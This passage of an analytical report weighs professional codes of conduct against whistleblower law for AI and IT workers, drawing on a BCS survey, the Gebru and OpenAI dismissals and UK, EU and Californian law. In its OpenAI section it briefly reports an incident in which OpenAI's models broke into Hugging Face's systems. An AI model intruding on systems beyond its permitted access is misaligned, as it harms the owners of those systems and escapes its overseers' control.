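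Reporting a colleague to BCS is more awkward because the proof will often be confidential. BCS obliges members to notify it of another member's breach, but that obligation is not legislation, so it does not override the duty of confidentiality. A member who follows both rules literally has to report the breach without the confidential evidence. British law offers little help, because BCS, unlike the General Medical Council, is not one of the regulators to which workers can report on relatively easy terms. A member who sends company documents to BCS has to meet much the same legal conditions as one who sends them to a newspaper.

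### What BCS members said in 2023

From 10 to 29 August 2023, BCS surveyed its British members online about their experience of ethical problems, and 1,304 replied (BCS, 2023). In the full report, *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, 19% said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year, 69% said they had not, and 12% were unsure. BCS infers from the 69% that "about a third" of members had faced one, but that counts everyone who was unsure as having faced one.

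BCS also asked how respondents' organisations had supported them in raising the issue. Of those who answered, 41% had received no support and 35% had received informal support, such as a talk with a line manager. Of those without support, 13% said they had faced threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs.

The 13% is a share of the respondents who had no support, not of all IT professionals or of everyone who had faced an ethical challenge. BCS does not say how many people it represents. If only the roughly 248 people who had faced a challenge answered the question about support, about 102 had no support and 13 of them reported threats or left. If the unsure respondents answered too, the 13 rises to about 22, which is still under 2% of the sample. The figure also includes both people whose employers threatened them and people who resigned, perhaps for a better job.

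The sample also limits the findings. BCS invited all its British members, but the replies amount to about 2% of its total membership, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey is therefore better evidence that retaliation happens than of how often it happens. One respondent wrote that their employer had "threatened my job if I did it again". Another described an employer that listened, raised the concern with its customers and agreed safeguards with them. None of the published questions was about whether anyone had used the BCS code.

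### Timnit Gebru and Google

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including biased training data and environmental harm. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru replied that she would do so only if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had criticised the paper, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity.

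Google said it had accepted Timnit Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that her team had ignored relevant research in the paper and had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Members of the team replied that Google had often approved papers at such short notice. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Google later changed some of its procedures, but she did not return.

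Neither side appears to have relied on a professional code, although the dispute was largely about honest criticism of a company's technology. ACM was indirectly involved through its conference on fairness and accountability, which accepted the paper after its own peer review and published it in March 2021. The organisers also suspended Google's sponsorship that year. However, ACM had no means of protecting the job of the person who wrote the paper.

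### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company suspected a leak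 of model designs to an outside expert, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). In *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

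The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, including the press. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. They say Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, told his managers what he was doing, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also say Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Korbak separately said that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

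An outsider cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Korbak and colleagues do not deny having extensive contact with outside organisations, but they believe their jobs authorised it. The dispute is thus partly about permission, which BCS's confidentiality clause also depends on. A code cannot settle whether an employer gave permission when the employer's own rules were unclear. The three ask OpenAI to write down how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would do more to prevent a repeat than any professional code.

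No professional body seems to have intervened. The three researchers appeal to OpenAI's mission and the working norms of the time, while OpenAI appeals to its own policies. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, did intervene, writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Their letter, which has no legal force, called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", asked for a promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions.

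The House Democrats' letter also gives a clearer example of honest criticism failing. Citing The New York Times, it says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If this is accurate, the company carried on despite a warning of the kind that BCS, ACM and IEEE all ask their members to give.

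### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argue that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories at the launch, and the total later reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

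The letter shows that many AI employees will criticise the direction of their industry under their own names. It is poor evidence that they can safely oppose an employer, because so many of their bosses agreed with them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Signing also disclosed no confidential information, and it did not commit anyone to refuse work, whereas some robotics researchers have pledged to refuse military or police projects. The accompanying comments are personal and do not bind the companies.

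The statement mentions no professional code or body. The signatories worked in the same industry and needed only a few sentences they could all accept to organise. ACM has had a code for decades, but its members at these companies have never publicly used it to produce anything similar.

### Legal protection in December 2026

The table compares the main laws and one American proposal.

| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Main gap for AI staff |
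|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | A crime, breach of a legal duty, miscarriage of justice, danger to health or safety, environmental damage, or a cover-up of these | Employer, lawyer or listed regulator; others on stricter conditions | No general AI regulator |
| European Union: Whistleblower Directive of 2019 | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer or public authority; the public in some cases | Dangers that break no listed law |
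| California: SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | Most employees fall outside it |
| United States: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI-related breaches of federal law, or serious dangers to the public | Employer, regulators or Congress | Not in force |

British whistleblowing law covers a broad range of subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. Dismissing somebody mainly for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, however short their employment was, and compensation has no upper limit. The lead on the repair project could report the misfiled gas leaks to the software company, to the Health and Safety Executive, or to the housing association, which is legally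 responsible for gas safety in its homes. Going to a journalist is riskier, because the lead would normally need to have told the employer or regulator already, or to have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, and a tribunal would still consider whether the disclosure was reasonable.

The EU directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report directly to an authority, and can go public if the authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive concerns breaches of law, so an engineer who thinks a lawful model is dangerous may have to rely on broader national rules.

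In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California responded in part with SB 53, approved on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It can protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for such a risk as 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

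Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. A worker who sues successfully can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025) criticised the law's whistleblower provisions overall but welcomed the protection for internal reports and the requirement to post notices of employees' rights in the workplace.

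The law protects a narrow group of "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). An engineer who trains a model and notices a danger may not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection given to safety staff, but it is a fair warning to everyone else. Other Californian employees have to rely on an older state law that protects reports of suspected illegality. Neither law would be much use to an engineer whose repair agent might misclassify a single gas leak, which would be dangerous but might be legal.

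SB 53 might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers either, though they worked on safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the permitted recipients as the attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers, which excludes private organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. The researchers also describe their outside contacts as ordinary, authorised work, and a whistleblower law does not protect such work if the employer later objects to it. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring would have a better claim if they could show that the weakness created a catastrophic risk.

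In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend protection to employees and contractors across the United States who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 lives. Workers who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could later go to court, and employers could not make workers waive these rights by contract. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

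These laws mainly protect people who report something, but an engineer may instead want to refuse to do the work. British law protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect other people from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), an appeal tribunal accepted that this could cover a chef who refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, because the people at risk can be members of the public. An engineer who refused to switch on a care robot with a faulty brake would have a similar argument. California protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. Neither rule covers someone who refuses to build a surveillance system because of what a future customer might do with it.

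### Katyal's argument for combining codes and whistleblowing

In 2019, Katyal proposed combining professional codes with whistleblower protection to address algorithms that discriminate, for example in job advertisements. The people who lose out often don't know that an algorithm is responsible, and if they sue, the company can refuse to reveal its code by claiming it as a trade secret. Professional codes might encourage developers to look for such bias, and Katyal quotes the BCS clauses on the public interest as an example. But companies have limited incentives to examine a profitable product, and self-regulation leaves the secrecy intact. Employees can see inside the system, so Katyal proposes protecting those who come forward.

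The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already provides part of that protection. It gives Americans immunity from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Katyal thought that lawyers had overlooked this provision and that it could open hidden algorithms to scrutiny. However, the immunity only stops a company from winning damages for the lost secret. The company can still dismiss the employee, and the immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

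Katyal also draws on research by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel that suggests a specific use for codes. Feldman and Lobel asked about 2,000 employees to predict what they and others would do if they discovered that their company was defrauding the government in a way that put the public at some risk. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a duty to report it could be enough to make them do so, and offering money could be counterproductive. Rewards had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor. Like the answers in the experiment with the ACM code, these were predictions about an imaginary case, and some people who expect to report misconduct would stay silent if their own job were at stake.

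If the finding holds, a code that obliges members to report dangers would prompt people who are already troubled to do so, and the law would limit the harm they suffered for it. Version 8 of the BCS code has no plain duty to raise a concern, which is the provision that Feldman and Lobel's research most supports. ACM's duty to report signs of risk fits that research better.

An employee can rely on a code of conduct and a whistleblower law together only where both cover the same disclosures, and they often don't. IEEE members promise to promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public, but California's SB 53 does not protect a member who does this by writing to a newspaper. A professional body could help by publishing a short guide for each country that lists, for each disclosure its code requires, the recipients the law accepts.

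### What a code adds for someone who objects

A code gives an objector a published reason for objecting, which can also have some legal value. In Britain, an internal warning can be a protected disclosure if it contains enough facts. "The testing isn't good enough" might fail, while "the agent filed two reports of a gas smell as routine in last month's test" should pass. A BCS member who follows the code by explaining risks and consequences to an employer in a dated document is therefore also building a legal case. The code could help to show that the member's concern was reasonable, but a breach of the code is not in itself a breach of law.

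American courts have considered whether a professional code can justify a refusal. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to testing a children's medicine that contained a high level of saccharin, and lost her role on the project. In 1980 the Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted that a professional code may sometimes express public policy, which would make it unlawful to dismiss someone for obeying it. But it found the Hippocratic oath too general to forbid this research, and Pierce lost. A court would probably find ACM's "avoid harm" too general as well. A clause forbidding members to certify results they know to be false would be more likely to protect an employee who refused.

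A company that accuses an engineer of leaking can also cite the code, because the engineer's own professional body forbids it. In the BCS code, the confidentiality clause is more definite than the clauses on the public interest.

Colleagues who have accepted the same code could make an objector harder to replace. But numbers alone did not get Gebru her job back, and her supporters at Google did not need a shared code to find one another. Employees can prepare a petition in a day even at companies where few of them belong to BCS, ACM or IEEE. A code's advantage is that members accept it before any dispute, when nobody yet knows whose job will be at risk, but this advantage is largely theoretical until membership grows.

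Professional bodies have occasionally defended engineers who raised safety concerns. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train control. Later that year a fault in the control system caused a train to run past the end of the line, injuring several people. When the engineers sued, IEEE argued in a brief to the court that an engineer's contract contains an implied promise not to dismiss them for trying in good faith to protect public safety, as their profession's ethics require. The engineers settled before the court ruled on this argument, and IEEE later gave them an award.

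IEEE's intervention came nearly three years after the dismissals and did not restore anybody's job. But it gave the engineers the support of an institution with more standing than they had, and it could have changed the law for others. BCS or ACM could do the same for an AI researcher without deciding who was telling the truth, since IEEE argued only about the principle.

Help would be more useful before a dismissal than after it. Protect, a British charity, gives workers free and confidential advice on whistleblowing, but its advisers are not specialists in machine learning. BCS could offer technical advice alongside it. An engineer who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming could then ask an experienced outsider before accusing anyone. The confidentiality clause would be an obstacle here too, because the engineer would need the employer's permission to show the adviser the result.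 Employers could grant that permission in the employment contract. Senior AI researchers are in a good position to ask for it before they sign, because several companies compete to hire them.
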